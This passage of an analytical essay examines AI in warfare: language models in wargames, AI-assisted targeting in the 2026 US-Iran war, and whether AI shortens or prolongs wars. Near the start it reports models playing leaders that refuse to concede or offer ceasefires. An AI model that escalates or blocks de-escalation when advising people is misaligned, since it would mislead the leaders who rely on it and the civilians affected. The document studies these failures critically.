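The models in these games played leaders, whereas a decision-support system would advise one. A model playing Premier Beta is given a proud character and a reputation to protect, so its refusal to concede may only reflect the role. The same model might list several possible terms for ending a war if a leader asked for them. The models in Payne's games also had no cabinet to question them and no human leader to overrule them. The games can't measure how often a real leader would follow a model's advice.

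Simulated wars are better evidence of how much a model's answers depend on its goal, its deadline and the odds it receives, because an AI adviser depends on the same kinds of input. But running a game more times does not remove a bias. League and Dawson compare this to weighing meat repeatedly with the butcher's thumb on the scale. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier, which suggests that the model was reproducing history. A model asked how a war will end may likewise repeat the ending of a famous one.

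The games may be most relevant when a military uses a model to play the enemy. Panda and Reddie recommend models as assistants that help people think through an adversary's likely responses, but they also believe the models' training texts contain too little about de-escalation. In the rocket war, staff might run 500 simulated negotiations with such a model. If the model never offered a ceasefire, they might tell the leader that the enemy would never settle. The real enemy might be ready to stop fighting in return for a prisoner exchange, but the leader would have little reason to ask.

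## The Iran war of 2026

Unlike language models in wargames, real leaders have voters to persuade that they are winning. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used AI heavily from the first day, and President Trump has repeatedly declared victory, though the war was still going on in early December. The war is therefore the best real case for studying whether leaders who can strike very fast come to believe that they are winning.

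### From February to December

The opening airstrikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and countries allied with the United States. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow channel through which oil tankers leave the Persian Gulf. Trump initially said the war would last four to five weeks, according to The Korea Times' *How Trump's goals for Iran war shifted over six months* (2026).

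On 8 April the United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire, with Pakistan mediating. Talks in Islamabad failed four days later, and the United States imposed a naval blockade on Iran. Trump then extended the ceasefire indefinitely, though both sides broke it repeatedly. On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final settlement. Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium, and the United States waived sanctions so that Iran could sell its oil freely. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) called the waiver a major concession from Washington.

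The memorandum held for three weeks. At indirect talks in Doha that ended on 1 July, negotiators went back over issues supposedly settled in June and made no progress on the nuclear programme. The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that Iran wanted international recognition of its control over the strait and planned to charge ships a toll from mid-August. On 7 July, attacks damaged three merchant ships in the strait, and American forces bombed Iran early the next day. Both governments said the new attacks violated the June deal, according to ABC13 Houston's *CENTCOM launches 'powerful' airstrikes in response to Iranian attacks* (2026).

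The United States then carried out strikes around the strait for about two weeks. Trump paused them on 24 July, and on 2 August he announced that the United States would stop attacking under a deal reached by its allies in the region. He said the deal would fully reopen the strait and end the Iranian nuclear threat (La Nación, *Trump anunció que Estados Unidos cesará los ataques contra Irán*, 2026). Two days later another ship was hit, and Washington and Tehran were contradicting each other about whether they were in talks (The Irish Times, *Status of US-Iran talks uncertain as ship struck in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). By early September American forces had hit at least two Iranian oil tankers under what *Iranian Oil Tankers In The Cross Hairs Of New U.S. Campaign* (Altman, 2026) calls a tanker-for-a-tanker policy.

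At the time of writing, the fighting centres on the blockade and the strait. On 6 December American forces said they had disabled an Angolan-flagged tanker trying to get past the blockade. The next day Iran said another tanker had hit a mine, though shipping trackers blamed a projectile. An American F-16 had crashed on 4 December, apparently after friendly fire. *Iran War Day 283* (Day, 2026) reports all three incidents and quotes Trump saying that the United States "can finish them off whenever we want".

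### Strike counts, victory claims and war aims

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), puts the number of targets struck at more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. That is about 400 a day after the first day. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated that American forces had sunk 90 percent of Iran's regular fleet and half of the small attack boats of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's separate elite force. They had also destroyed more than 95 percent of Iran's naval mines, according to Long War Journal's *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026).

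The declarations of victory began while the count was still rising. On 9 March Trump called the war "very complete, pretty much". On 11 March he said "We won" and that the war had been over in the first hour, in remarks quoted by The Intercept's *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (2026). In early April he said his objectives were almost complete. When the ceasefire began, the United States claimed "a historic and overwhelming victory on the battlefield", and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran no longer threatened his country's existence. NDTV's *US claims victory in Iran conflict despite ongoing ceasefire talks in Islamabad* reports both claims. In late August Trump was still saying that the United States had won. But on 26 November, more than eight months after saying "We won", he spoke of victory as still ahead, telling American troops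 that "we have victory at hand" and that it would come whenever he wanted, as Nicastro (2026) reports in *Iran War Day 273*.

What the war had achieved depends on which aim one looks at. On missiles, the table draws on Sullivan (2026), in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, a Reuters explainer, and on the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, which summarises press reports of classified American intelligence. Daily Dispatch's *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters piece, has the June verdict on the nuclear programme. The White House's claim of regime change comes from Ynet's *Nearing the end?*

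| War aim | What American officials claimed | What others found |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy Iran's missiles | After a month, strikes had destroyed a third of the arsenal and probably damaged, destroyed or buried another third | Iran kept about 70 percent of its missiles and mobile launchers, and regained access to about 90 percent of its underground missile sites |
| End its nuclear programme | Trump said in August that a new deal would end the nuclear threat | The programme was largely intact in June, and the issue remained unsettled in late August |
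| Change its regime | The White House described the killing of Iran's leaders as regime change | Khamenei's son now leads the country |
| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz | American forces had destroyed more than 95 percent of Iran's mines | Iran regained the use of 30 of its 33 missile sites along the strait, and few tankers were risking the passage in November |

The two sets of missile figures may both be right. If the strikes destroyed a third of the arsenal and buried much of another third, Iran would have had about two-thirds left after digging out what it could. A strike that collapses a tunnel entrance counts as a success on the day it happens, even if the missiles inside are usable again a month later.

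Nobody outside Iran knew how many missiles it had before the war. Estimates ranged from 2,500 to 6,000, so 70 percent of the stockpile could be anywhere from 1,750 to 4,200 missiles. The higher figure is well above the lowest prewar estimate. A leader who hears that strikes have destroyed 30 percent of the missiles therefore still doesn't know how many Iran can fire.

Destroying nearly all of Iran's mines could still fail to reopen the strait. In 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran had more than 5,000. If it still had about that many in February, destroying 95 percent of them would leave around 250. If 50 mines are enough to frighten most shipowners away, destroying 4,950 would not reopen the strait, even though the task would be 99 percent complete by count.

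One of the April claims soon proved wrong. PolitiFact quotes an official statement that the campaign had left Iran's military "combat-ineffective for years to come". By September, an Iranian strike had reportedly damaged American warplanes.

The Intercept concludes that Trump achieved none of his stated goals. That is too harsh if one of them was to destroy Iran's military capabilities, since Iran's regular navy suffered severe losses. Michigan Public's *What has the U.S. war with Iran accomplished?* (2026) more cautiously called the goals mostly unmet at the April ceasefire, and noted that there had been no crisis in the Strait of Hormuz before the war. By late August, one of Washington's main aims was to reopen the strait, which would put the United States back where it was on 27 February.

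### What AI is known to have done

In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy for the American military. Commanders used Maven when the war began. Less than two weeks later, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the American side of the war as head of Central Command, said his forces were using a variety of advanced AI tools that let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

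O'Connor says the first day's strikes happened with Maven's help, and the public evidence does not go much further. This could mean that an algorithm found most of the targets, or that analysts had chosen them months earlier and used Maven to match them with aircraft. The second possibility is plausible because the United States and Israel picked the day of the attack, so they had time to prepare a long list. The first day's thousand targets are good evidence of how fast American forces could strike, but weaker evidence of how fast AI could find targets.

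One of those first-day strikes killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, at a girls' school in the town of Minab. Press reports have blamed outdated intelligence and too much reliance on AI. If those reports are right, a fast system acted on an assumption that nobody had checked.

No published source says that an AI system told American leaders they were winning, or estimated when Iran would give in. The former officials in O'Connor's article say the systems largely performed their tasks as programmed, although its headline says that AI "betrayed" Trump's war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the military mainly uses targeting systems to produce as many valuable targets as possible. He said the systems don't address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory.

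### Two minutes of explosions

The best-documented distortion in what Trump saw came from people. NBC News reported on 25 March, citing three current American officials and a former one, that military officials were compiling a daily video for him. It usually ran about two minutes and showed the biggest and most successful strikes of the previous 48 hours. One official described it as a series of clips of "stuff blowing up". Nothing in the reporting suggests that AI chose or edited the clips.

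Some of Trump's allies worried that he might not be receiving or absorbing the whole picture, according to the extracts in Mediaite's *Trump Gets Daily Video War Briefings of 'Stuff Blowing Up'*. When an Iranian strike damaged five American refuelling planes in Saudi Arabia, Trump reportedly learned about it first from the press, according to Particle.news' *Trump Is Shown Daily Two-Minute Iran War Highlights That Emphasize U.S. Strikes*, which adds that the White House rejected the claim that he was getting a narrow view of the war. The Daily Beast quotes one official who defended the daily video to NBC by saying "we can't tell him every single thing that happens".

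That is a fair point about any briefing, but it does not justify choosing only successes. At 400 targets a day, there were about 800 strikes to choose from in each 48-hour period. If each clip lasted ten seconds, a two-minute video would show 12 of them. Suppose 80 percent of strikes succeeded in a good week and only 5 percent in a terrible one. Even the terrible week would produce 40 successes every 48 hours, more than three times as many as would fit in the video. Trump would see much the same video in either week, which makes it almost completely uninformative in Blanken and Lepore's terms.

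The video would have done little harm if Trump knew it was uninformative. He also talked to military and intelligence advisers and foreign leaders, and he followed the news. The officials behind the leaks disliked the arrangement, and they could not know how much weight he gave the video. His optimism also outlasted the conditions NBC described. He was still promising victory in late November, when American forces were mainly enforcing a blockade and there was far less bombing to film.

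### When the targets ran short

In July Admiral Cooper, the CENTCOM chief, told Washington that American forces were running out of targets. O'Connor's brief mention of this could suggest that there was little left to bomb anywhere in Iran. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* gives a fuller account, relaying an Axios report that cites two people familiar with Cooper's position.

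Cooper said the two-week campaign around the Strait of Hormuz had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, and that his forces had already struck most of the campaign's targets. Trump could return to major combat and attack the 20 percent of targets left over from Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign that had begun in February. Unless he chose to do that, Cooper saw no purpose in continuing the limited bombing.

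The remaining 20 percent amounted to at least 3,250 targets, if the 80 percent that American forces had already hit included the first month's 13,000 and the two reports counted targets in the same way. The list had run out only within the limits the government had set for the campaign.

Within those limits, the shortage did work as a signal. Cooper in effect asked the White House to choose between stopping and widening the war, and gave his judgment on whether more bombing would achieve anything. Trump had been leaning towards resuming heavier fighting, but he began to change his mind on the evening of 23 July and ordered the pause the next day. The sources told Axios that Cooper's advice had influenced him.

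Other reasons to stop came up in the same week. Caine had privately warned Hegseth and Trump that a shortage of air-defence interceptors could make it harder to protect American forces and allies. Omani officials were travelling to Tehran to negotiate over the strait, and two senior officials from the region said the United States had paused the strikes to avoid disrupting the talks. The military brought Trump a new strike plan on the day he decided to stop, so it evidently still had targets.

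The episode is evidence against the fear that AI will produce targets without end. American forces had the AI system Maven, and Cooper, a commander, still reported that the useful targets were nearly gone. He may have reached that conclusion by considering the purpose of the strikes, or the target list may have shrunk simply because the campaign covered a short stretch of coast. The reports don't describe how his staff drew up the list.

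His advice also covered only the bombing campaign. The strait did not reopen, and within six weeks the two sides were attacking each other again. The shortage of targets was a good reason for Trump to stop bombing, but he could not infer from it what terms Iran would accept.

### Did leaders mistake speed for victory?

Feldstein thinks leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the war in Iran did not bear them out. He also makes a milder claim, that focusing too much on how many targets American forces struck, and too little on the broader objectives, damaged the chances of a meaningful victory. The milder claim could be true even if no leader believed that 13,000 strikes meant the war was won.

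The events of March fit the stronger claim well. Trump came close to equating speed with victory when he said the war was over in the first hour. When Cooper praised AI tools that month, he too emphasized deciding faster than the enemy. If a thousand strikes in a day persuaded the president that Iran was beaten, what came next would have surprised him.

Later events fit this explanation less well. If strike counts were driving Trump's confidence, it should have fallen when the strikes became less frequent. But in late August, a month after the pause, he said the war was won, and in September he said Iran wanted a deal "quickly and badly". On 4 December he claimed that the blockade and sanctions were devastating Iran. Those later claims were about economic pressure, which strike counts don't measure.

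The government also had plenty of discouraging information. Its intelligence agencies reported that most of Iran's missiles had survived. *Iran War Day 195* (Nicastro, 2026) reports that Trump's advisers warned that the war could last for the rest of his term, although he was saying it would end immediately after the November elections. Cooper, who had praised the speed of AI in March, was arguing by July that more bombing of the same kind would be pointless, so at least one of the people in charge did not confuse hitting targets with winning. Like several of Johnson's advisers during the Vietnam War, these officials knew more about the war's problems than the optimistic public statements suggested.

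None of this shows what Trump believed. A president who says "we won" may believe it, or he may be trying to discourage the enemy, reassure oil markets or please his supporters. Showing that Trump's judgment was distorted would require evidence of what he believed privately, and so far the public has mostly seen speeches.

Within weeks, the administration could report the share of Iran's mines it had destroyed to the nearest five percent, but its reasons for fighting were sometimes contradictory, as PolitiFact noted at the ceasefire. It probably put effort into measuring results that should have gone into deciding what those results were meant to achieve. It is unclear how much AI contributed to this, since American commanders in Vietnam did the same with paper forms.

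### Other reasons the war went on

Faith in bombing is much older than Maven, as MacArthur's confidence in 1950 showed. O'Connor compares Cooper's shortage of targets to remarks by General Curtis LeMay during the Korean War and by Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, about Afghanistan. Even without AI, an American president might well have expected an air campaign to defeat Iran in five weeks. AI may have strengthened that expectation by making the first day so spectacular, but Trump's forecast alone isn't enough evidence that it did.

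The midterm elections explain some of the timing. *Trump aides, fearing a midterm rout, push to keep Iran war 'quiet'* (Bose, Pamuk and Slattery, 2026) reported in September that senior aides wanted to keep the war contained until the vote on 3 November and would consider more military action afterwards. "November is a priority", one White House official said. The Republicans did badly anyway, and both Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed. A president has good reason to say that an unpopular war is nearly over, whatever his staff tell him, but less reason to keep fighting it after the election. Domestic politics therefore explains the victory claims better than it explains the length of the war.

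Israeli politics may matter too. Netanyahu has lost his majority, and analysts cited by Day expect his rival Gadi Eisenkot to be less able and less eager to press Trump for another round of heavy fighting. Stanley's work on Korea suggests that a change of leader is worth watching for, since new leaders often find it easier to stop fighting.

If a leader's aims shift, both his victory claims and his decision to keep fighting could be sincere. A president who mainly wanted to cripple Iran's navy could reasonably say in April that he had won. If he also wanted a new regime, an end to the nuclear programme and an open strait, he still had most of the war to fight. The Korea Times describes Washington shifting its emphasis over six months towards the strait and economic pressure, while other goals changed or faded. AP's *After six months of war in Iran* (2026) found no way out in sight. American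 aims in Afghanistan shifted similarly, though over many years.

Iran's leaders had a much lower standard for success. CSIS's *Who Is Winning the Iran War?* judged that the United States and Israel were doing well in traditional military terms, but that Iran believed, probably correctly, that it could achieve many of its own goals just by surviving the bombing. Destroyed launchers therefore mattered more to Washington than to Tehran. In September, while Trump was saying that Iran badly wanted a deal, Tehran dismissed talks and tied the reopening of the strait to its demands, according to The National's *Iran dismisses US talks as Strait of Hormuz crisis deepens* (2026). On 7 December, Iran's foreign ministry said the blockade would only make the country more determined.

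Trump seems to have been baffled that Iran would not make a deal. He told the troops in November that he was giving the Iranians every chance to make one, and wondered aloud whether they were crazy for not taking it. Fearon's model suggests instead that Trump misjudged how much Iran would put up with. American forces could correctly count 13,000 struck targets and still learn very little about how much more Iran would tolerate.

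The June memorandum also shows a clear commitment problem. On the day he signed it, Trump said he could still resume attacks, as The Business Times' *US and Iran presidents sign ceasefire agreement* (2026) reports. Iran had reason to believe him, since the United States and Israel had attacked it in June 2025 and again in February.

Some invented numbers show how much such a remark could matter. Suppose Iran values a lasting peace at 0.6, continued fighting at 0.4, and being attacked again after diluting its uranium at 0.2. If the chance of another attack is 40 percent, signing is worth 0.44 to Iran (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.2), so it should sign. If the threat raises that chance to 60 percent, signing is worth only 0.36, and Iran does better to fight on. In that case, a threat that Trump meant as pressure would have led Iran to reject the deal.

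The United States also doubted Iran's promises, and each government could cite the July attacks as proof that the other had broken its word. Better intelligence about missiles would not have removed that distrust, and might have deepened it by showing Washington how fast Iran was repairing its launch sites.

Distrust and the dispute over who controls the strait seem to best explain why the war has gone on since July. Both sides could see that ships were not getting through safely, but they disagreed about what it would take to change that. Feldstein's argument is more useful for explaining the first weeks, when American leaders expected a quick win. But an old faith in air power also helps explain that expectation, and nobody can yet say how much AI added to that faith.

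### Records that would show AI's share

The first evidence to check would be Maven's logs, which should show whether an analyst or an algorithm first proposed each target, how long someone spent checking it, and how often people rejected the software's suggestions. Feldstein's case that AI made the scale of the attack possible would be much stronger if algorithms had found 900 of the first day's 1,000 targets in the last week of February. If analysts had chosen those 900 before the war, AI's main contribution would have been scheduling the strikes.

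Dated copies of the target lists and the rules for adding to them would help explain Cooper's advice. They would show whether the Hormuz list shrank because Iran had less left to hit or because the campaign's planners had set narrow limits on what could go on it.

The damage estimates matter more because they bear directly on what leaders thought the bombing had achieved. Investigators would need the first estimate for each strike, a record of whether software or an analyst made it, and the later finding. Suppose AI had put launcher losses at 60 percent, analysts had put them at 40 percent, and the true figure turned out to be 30 percent. Both estimates would have made leaders too optimistic. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, makes a point similar to O'Connor's, that a military can't tell whether AI is helping unless it checks the effects.

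Finally, somebody would have to establish whether those estimates reached the president and influenced him. That would require the briefing papers, the full set of daily videos, any summaries that staff wrote with a language model, and the instructions they gave it. It would also require notes of the meetings in which Trump decided to attack, to accept the ceasefire and to pause the strikes on 24 July. If he cited the number of targets struck as a reason to expect Iran's surrender, the stronger form of Feldstein's claim is probably right. How much AI contributed would depend on whether software had produced or inflated the numbers he cited. If he mostly talked about oil prices, interceptors and the elections, he may have used the strike count for little more than public announcements.

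Historians eventually got papers of this kind for the Vietnam War, but the Pentagon has not yet published even its investigation of the school strike in Minab, Iran.

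## Whether AI would lengthen or shorten wars

The Iran war has already lasted far longer than the four to five weeks that Trump forecast, but one war can't show whether AI makes wars longer. The arguments that AI would lengthen or shorten wars mostly concern two quantities in the bargaining model: how much each country loses by fighting on, and how much the countries' estimates of who will win differ. AI could plausibly increase or decrease either one.

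### Faster fights and longer wars

Konaev (2019), in *With AI, We'll See Faster Fights, but Longer Wars*, considers fighting in cities. AI speeds up each fight by helping commanders sort drone video and choose targets sooner. Robotic scouts can also meet ambushes and mines before soldiers do, and self-driving trucks can carry supplies along dangerous roads. Konaev argues that an army with fewer casualties and steadier supplies can endure a longer war, and that its leaders will have less reason to stop short of victory.

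Konaev's precedent is the American drone campaign against terrorist groups, which had gone on for nearly two decades by 2019. Most Americans supported it because it was fairly inexpensive and didn't endanger their troops, although the strikes killed civilians and the evidence that they worked was mixed. The campaign shows that a government can keep up violence for a long time when it is inexpensive and puts few of its own troops at risk. It is weaker evidence about large wars, where machines may not keep casualties low. Konaev named Russia among the autocracies that were becoming less willing to risk heavy losses. Since then Russia has had about 1.4 million people killed or wounded in Ukraine, according to the website Vision of Humanity. Drones are used widely in that war, but they have not kept casualties low, and Russia has not stopped fighting.

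RAND, an American research organisation, has studied the related question of whether more wars would start if fighting meant fewer casualties and lower material costs. Its summary of *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* lists this as one of the six. RAND's researchers think AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly, partly because leaders usually try to contain crises and nuclear weapons deter attacks. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a RAND doctoral dissertation, tested part of the casualty argument on the Russian public and found that robotic weapons made no significant difference to support for a military intervention. This counts against the idea that people will back a war because machines are fighting it, but the scenario was about starting a war, and the public may feel differently after years of casualties.

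Robots could also prolong a war because a country can replace them faster than it can replace soldiers. A RAND report from January 2026 found that 950 cheap drones would beat a force of better ones, according to ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. If that is right, armies will buy large numbers of weapons they expect to lose.

If country A destroys 3,000 of country B's drones a month while B's factories make 3,000, then after a year A's leader will have heard about 36,000 destroyed drones, but B will have as many as it started with. Westmoreland faced the same problem in Vietnam when he compared enemy deaths with enemy recruits. *Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019) concludes that beating an enemy's robots achieves little if the enemy can build more, so the winner will be tempted to attack the factories. If that worked, the war might end sooner.

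### Cheap fighting and overconfidence together

Lower costs do not prevent a deal by themselves. In the bargaining model, suppose B puts A's chance of winning at 0.5 and would lose 0.1 by fighting on, so it will concede at most 0.60. The least that A will accept is its own estimate minus its costs:

| A's estimate of its chance of winning | A's minimum if fighting on costs it 0.10 | A's minimum if fighting on costs it 0.02 |
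|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

Only the last figure is above 0.60. A deal still exists if A is overconfident but its war losses are high, or if its war losses are low but its estimate is correct. No deal exists when AI cuts A's war losses from 0.10 to 0.02 and A also overestimates its chances.

If A's estimate is correct, the lower cost lets A hold out for better terms, and a leader who does so has not misjudged anything. But the lower cost also means that a deal is possible only if the gap between the two sides' estimates is no more than 0.12, down from 0.20. An optimistic report can therefore prolong the war even if it would not have prevented a deal at the higher cost.

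The same equipment might both reduce losses and inflate confidence. An army that replaces foot patrols with drones loses fewer soldiers and collects thousands of hours of video of successful strikes. The American Conservative's *Artificial Intelligence Will Make Our Forever Wars Truly Forever* warns that AI will appear to shrink the costs of war and may give commanders unmerited confidence. It predicted that AI would make the war in Afghanistan easier to continue. The United States left in 2021, but machines had not taken over most of the fighting by then, so the withdrawal hardly tests that claim.

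Impressive technology has encouraged overconfidence before. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* gives the example of Germany in 1914, whose excellent railways and arms industry helped persuade its leaders that they could defeat France quickly. They misjudged the damage the war would do as well as their chances of winning. A leader with AI might make both mistakes, because a war that kills few of a country's soldiers may still be very expensive and damage its trade and alliances.

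AI can also raise the enemy's costs, which makes peace easier. If the machines that cut A's costs to 0.02 also raised B's from 0.10 to 0.20, B would concede up to 0.70, and any deal between 0.63 and 0.70 would suit both sides. However, Lindsay points out that B can't tell whether A is using machines because they work well or because A is unwilling to lose people. If B suspects A fears casualties, it may hold out and attack A's civilians, hoping that A will give up. Lindsay cites research consistent with this, which found that militants under drone attack tended to carry out more terrorist attacks against civilians.

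Gartzke argues that fighting with machines is also a poor way to learn about the enemy. Battles between robots show which side has the better robots, but little about how much either side is willing to suffer. Fearon identified uncertainty about that willingness as a separate reason why opponents fail to reach a deal. In a war between robots and people, the weaker side has good reason to avoid a decisive battle and wait, so Gartzke expects such wars to last longer. But he also thinks the side with the robots might leave after losing relatively few people, as the United States left Somalia, so a weaker enemy could end the war early by killing some of that side's citizens. All this is theory, since nobody has yet fought a war without human combatants.

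Others expect long wars for different reasons. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues that fear, honour and interest will make wars between machines easier to start and harder to finish. It also quotes the military analyst Paul Scharre, who thinks widespread military AI could reduce human control and make wars harder to end. Lindsay (2023) worries about small wars that continue indefinitely while hardly anyone notices the suffering they cause.

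### Ways AI could bring peace sooner

If wars continue because the two sides disagree about who will win, better information should shorten them. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* cites a 2021 study by Early and Gartzke, which found that states with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to be involved in disputes with high casualties. Satellites make armies harder to hide and surprise attacks less useful, and AI that analyzes the images could strengthen both effects. But the finding doesn't show whether satellites make wars end sooner. States with satellites also tend to be rich and powerful, which may give their enemies other reasons for caution.

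*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents several views of AI that can match people at most valuable tasks. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the arrival of such AI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings between states. She thinks the greater danger is a long period before then in which governments are unsure what their rivals' systems can do. Karl Mueller, another contributor, emphasises that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Better forecasts would therefore help only if leaders on both sides trusted them.

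A simple calculation shows how faster learning could shorten a war while lower costs lengthen it. Suppose the two sides' estimates differ by 0.30 when a war begins, and fighting brings them 0.02 closer each month. If their combined costs of fighting on are 0.20, a deal becomes possible after five months, when the gap has shrunk to 0.20. The table shows what happens if AI doubles the speed of learning, lowers the combined costs to 0.12, or does both.

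| Combined costs of fighting on | Gap shrinks by 0.02 a month | Gap shrinks by 0.04 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 months | 2.5 months |
| 0.12 | 9 months | 4.5 months |

With both changes, a deal becomes possible slightly sooner than without AI. If Gartzke is right that each side learns less when fighting costs less, the gap might shrink by only 0.01 a month. With combined costs of 0.12, a deal would then take 18 months. The numbers are invented, but they show why lower costs of fighting with AI aren't enough to predict longer wars.

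AI might also shorten wars by helping one side win quickly. The American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq met little effective resistance, and a large advantage in AI might produce more such campaigns. Such an advantage might also lead weak opponents to concede before a war starts. But the Taliban fought on for twenty years after their government fell, so a quick conquest doesn't guarantee a short war. James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a huge advantage in AI would not make it safe to invade a country with nuclear weapons.

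Only 30 percent of wars between states end with one side winning, according to CSIS's *Peace, Ceasefire, or Stalemate?*, which draws on data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. To shorten the rest, AI would have to help the two sides reach a settlement, or at least stop fighting.

*AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* suggests that AI could make agreements cheaper to monitor in real time. During a ceasefire in the rocket war, drones and image recognition could watch the border and report a new launcher within hours. This would ease the commitment problem, because each side would worry less about a secret build-up. It would not solve the problem, since somebody would still have to act when the drones found a launcher.

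### Searching for terms in Ukraine

AI could also search for terms that both sides would accept. In CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen tried this for the war in Ukraine. They gave a language model 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks between Russia and Ukraine. Their system looked up relevant passages in these documents before answering, which makes invented claims less likely.

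Reynolds and Jensen deliberately ordered their questions, asking first what past agreements had in common, then what the articles said about Ukraine, and then what might obstruct a deal. The answers largely matched existing research and focused on security guarantees, territory, outside monitoring and the domestic groups that might try to wreck a peace.

Finally, Reynolds and Jensen asked the model for three draft agreements. The least ambitious had a ceasefire and a Russian withdrawal, but no security guarantees for Ukraine or international monitoring. The middle one added monitoring, a buffer zone, a non-aggression pact and Ukrainian neutrality. The most ambitious included a mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia, which would have obliged Ukraine to help defend its invader. When the researchers asked for terms that suited Ukraine better, the model dropped the pact and proposed that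 Ukraine remain non-aligned while keeping the option of joining NATO. They could not see how those two terms were compatible.

All three original drafts had Russian troops leave Ukraine, though Russia was hardening its demands at the time. The model wrote documents that resembled peace agreements, but the experiment did not measure whether either government would prefer them to fighting on. Reynolds and Jensen recommend the method for exploring options alongside expert judgment, and the drafts seem good enough for that. "The model doesn't have values or really make judgments," Jensen says in Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025).

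Another CSIS tool, the simulator in *Strategic Headwinds*, comes closer to measuring a bargaining range. Users build an agreement from 20 possible provisions. Experts scored how well each provision would satisfy Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe, and how flexible each party would be about it. The simulator also shows the level of satisfaction below which a party would probably abandon the talks.

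CSIS's *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* compares the experts' and a language model's answers to the same survey. Both sets of answers were positive about Western investment in rebuilding Ukraine and described recognition of Russia's territorial gains as a danger to a deal. The model's answers were much less favourable to easing sanctions and indicated more room for bargaining over NATO. The agreement is only modest evidence that both are right, because the model was probably trained on the same kind of analysis that the experts read and write.

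The scores for Russia are outsiders' estimates of what its leaders want, and what those leaders will accept depends on how they think the war is going. Suppose a package scores 6 out of 10 for Russia and the experts think Russia would walk away below 5. The simulator will show a workable deal. But if Putin's generals have wrongly told him that Ukraine is about to collapse, he may reject anything below 8. A tool that searches for terms can't correct his mistaken view of the war.

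Mediators may find such tools most useful for routine work. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, draws on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. The mediators struggled most with fragmented information and the number of parties, and AI could help them by translating and summarising documents. They also worried about confidentiality. If a mediator told an insecure system the minimum terms one side would accept, the other side might learn them and could then refuse to offer more.

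### When both sides have AI

If both armies use AI, their estimates might converge. Both can buy commercial satellite pictures and collect drone video of the same front line, and similar programs should draw similar conclusions from them. A mistake shared by both programs would not necessarily prevent a deal.

Each side will also have data the other lacks. Suppose A's software counts 40 burnt launchers, but B knows that 25 of them were decoys. A puts its chance of winning at 0.65, while B puts A's chance at 0.45. Both may have reasoned well from the data they had. If each side's costs of fighting are 0.10, the gap of 0.20 leaves only one possible deal, at 0.55. If AI has halved both sides' costs, no deal is possible. B could tell A about the decoys, but A might not believe B, and if it did, A would learn what to look for next time.

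Armies have good reason to keep such gaps open. The RAND report on cheap drones, Burdette's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), advises the American military to look for ways to use AI for deception as well as mass. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* describes a model by Meirowitz and Sartori in which states that begin with no military secrets may deliberately create some, for example by arming unpredictably. Better prediction could therefore lead states to try harder to be unpredictable. Governments might also trust only their own country's forecasting systems and dismiss the enemy's as propaganda.

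Even if both sides had full access to the same data, they might still judge success differently. If American software tracked destroyed missiles and Iranian software tracked the government's survival, both programs could correctly report that their side was doing well.

The war in Ukraine is the clearest case so far of both sides using AI. According to an opinion article in The Hill, Russia and Ukraine have both used it on an unprecedented scale, yet neither has gained a decisive advantage and the war has become one of attrition. That fits the prediction of longer wars, but Ukraine might have lost sooner without its drones. If so, AI prolonged the war by keeping the weaker side from defeat, which is not evidence that it distorted leaders' judgment.

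### Testing the predictions

Researchers could check several of these predictions against data on the length of wars. If Konaev is right, wars should last longer when automation has reduced an army's casualties. If Gartzke is right, wars of robots against people should last longer than similar wars between people, with more attacks on civilians by the weaker side. If better information shortens wars, serious peace offers should come sooner after the first battles. If AI brings quick victories, the share of wars between states that end in victory should rise above 30 percent. The bargaining model also implies that smaller losses from fighting should matter most when the two sides disagree about who will win. This prediction would be the hardest to test, because leaders rarely publish their real estimates of their chances.

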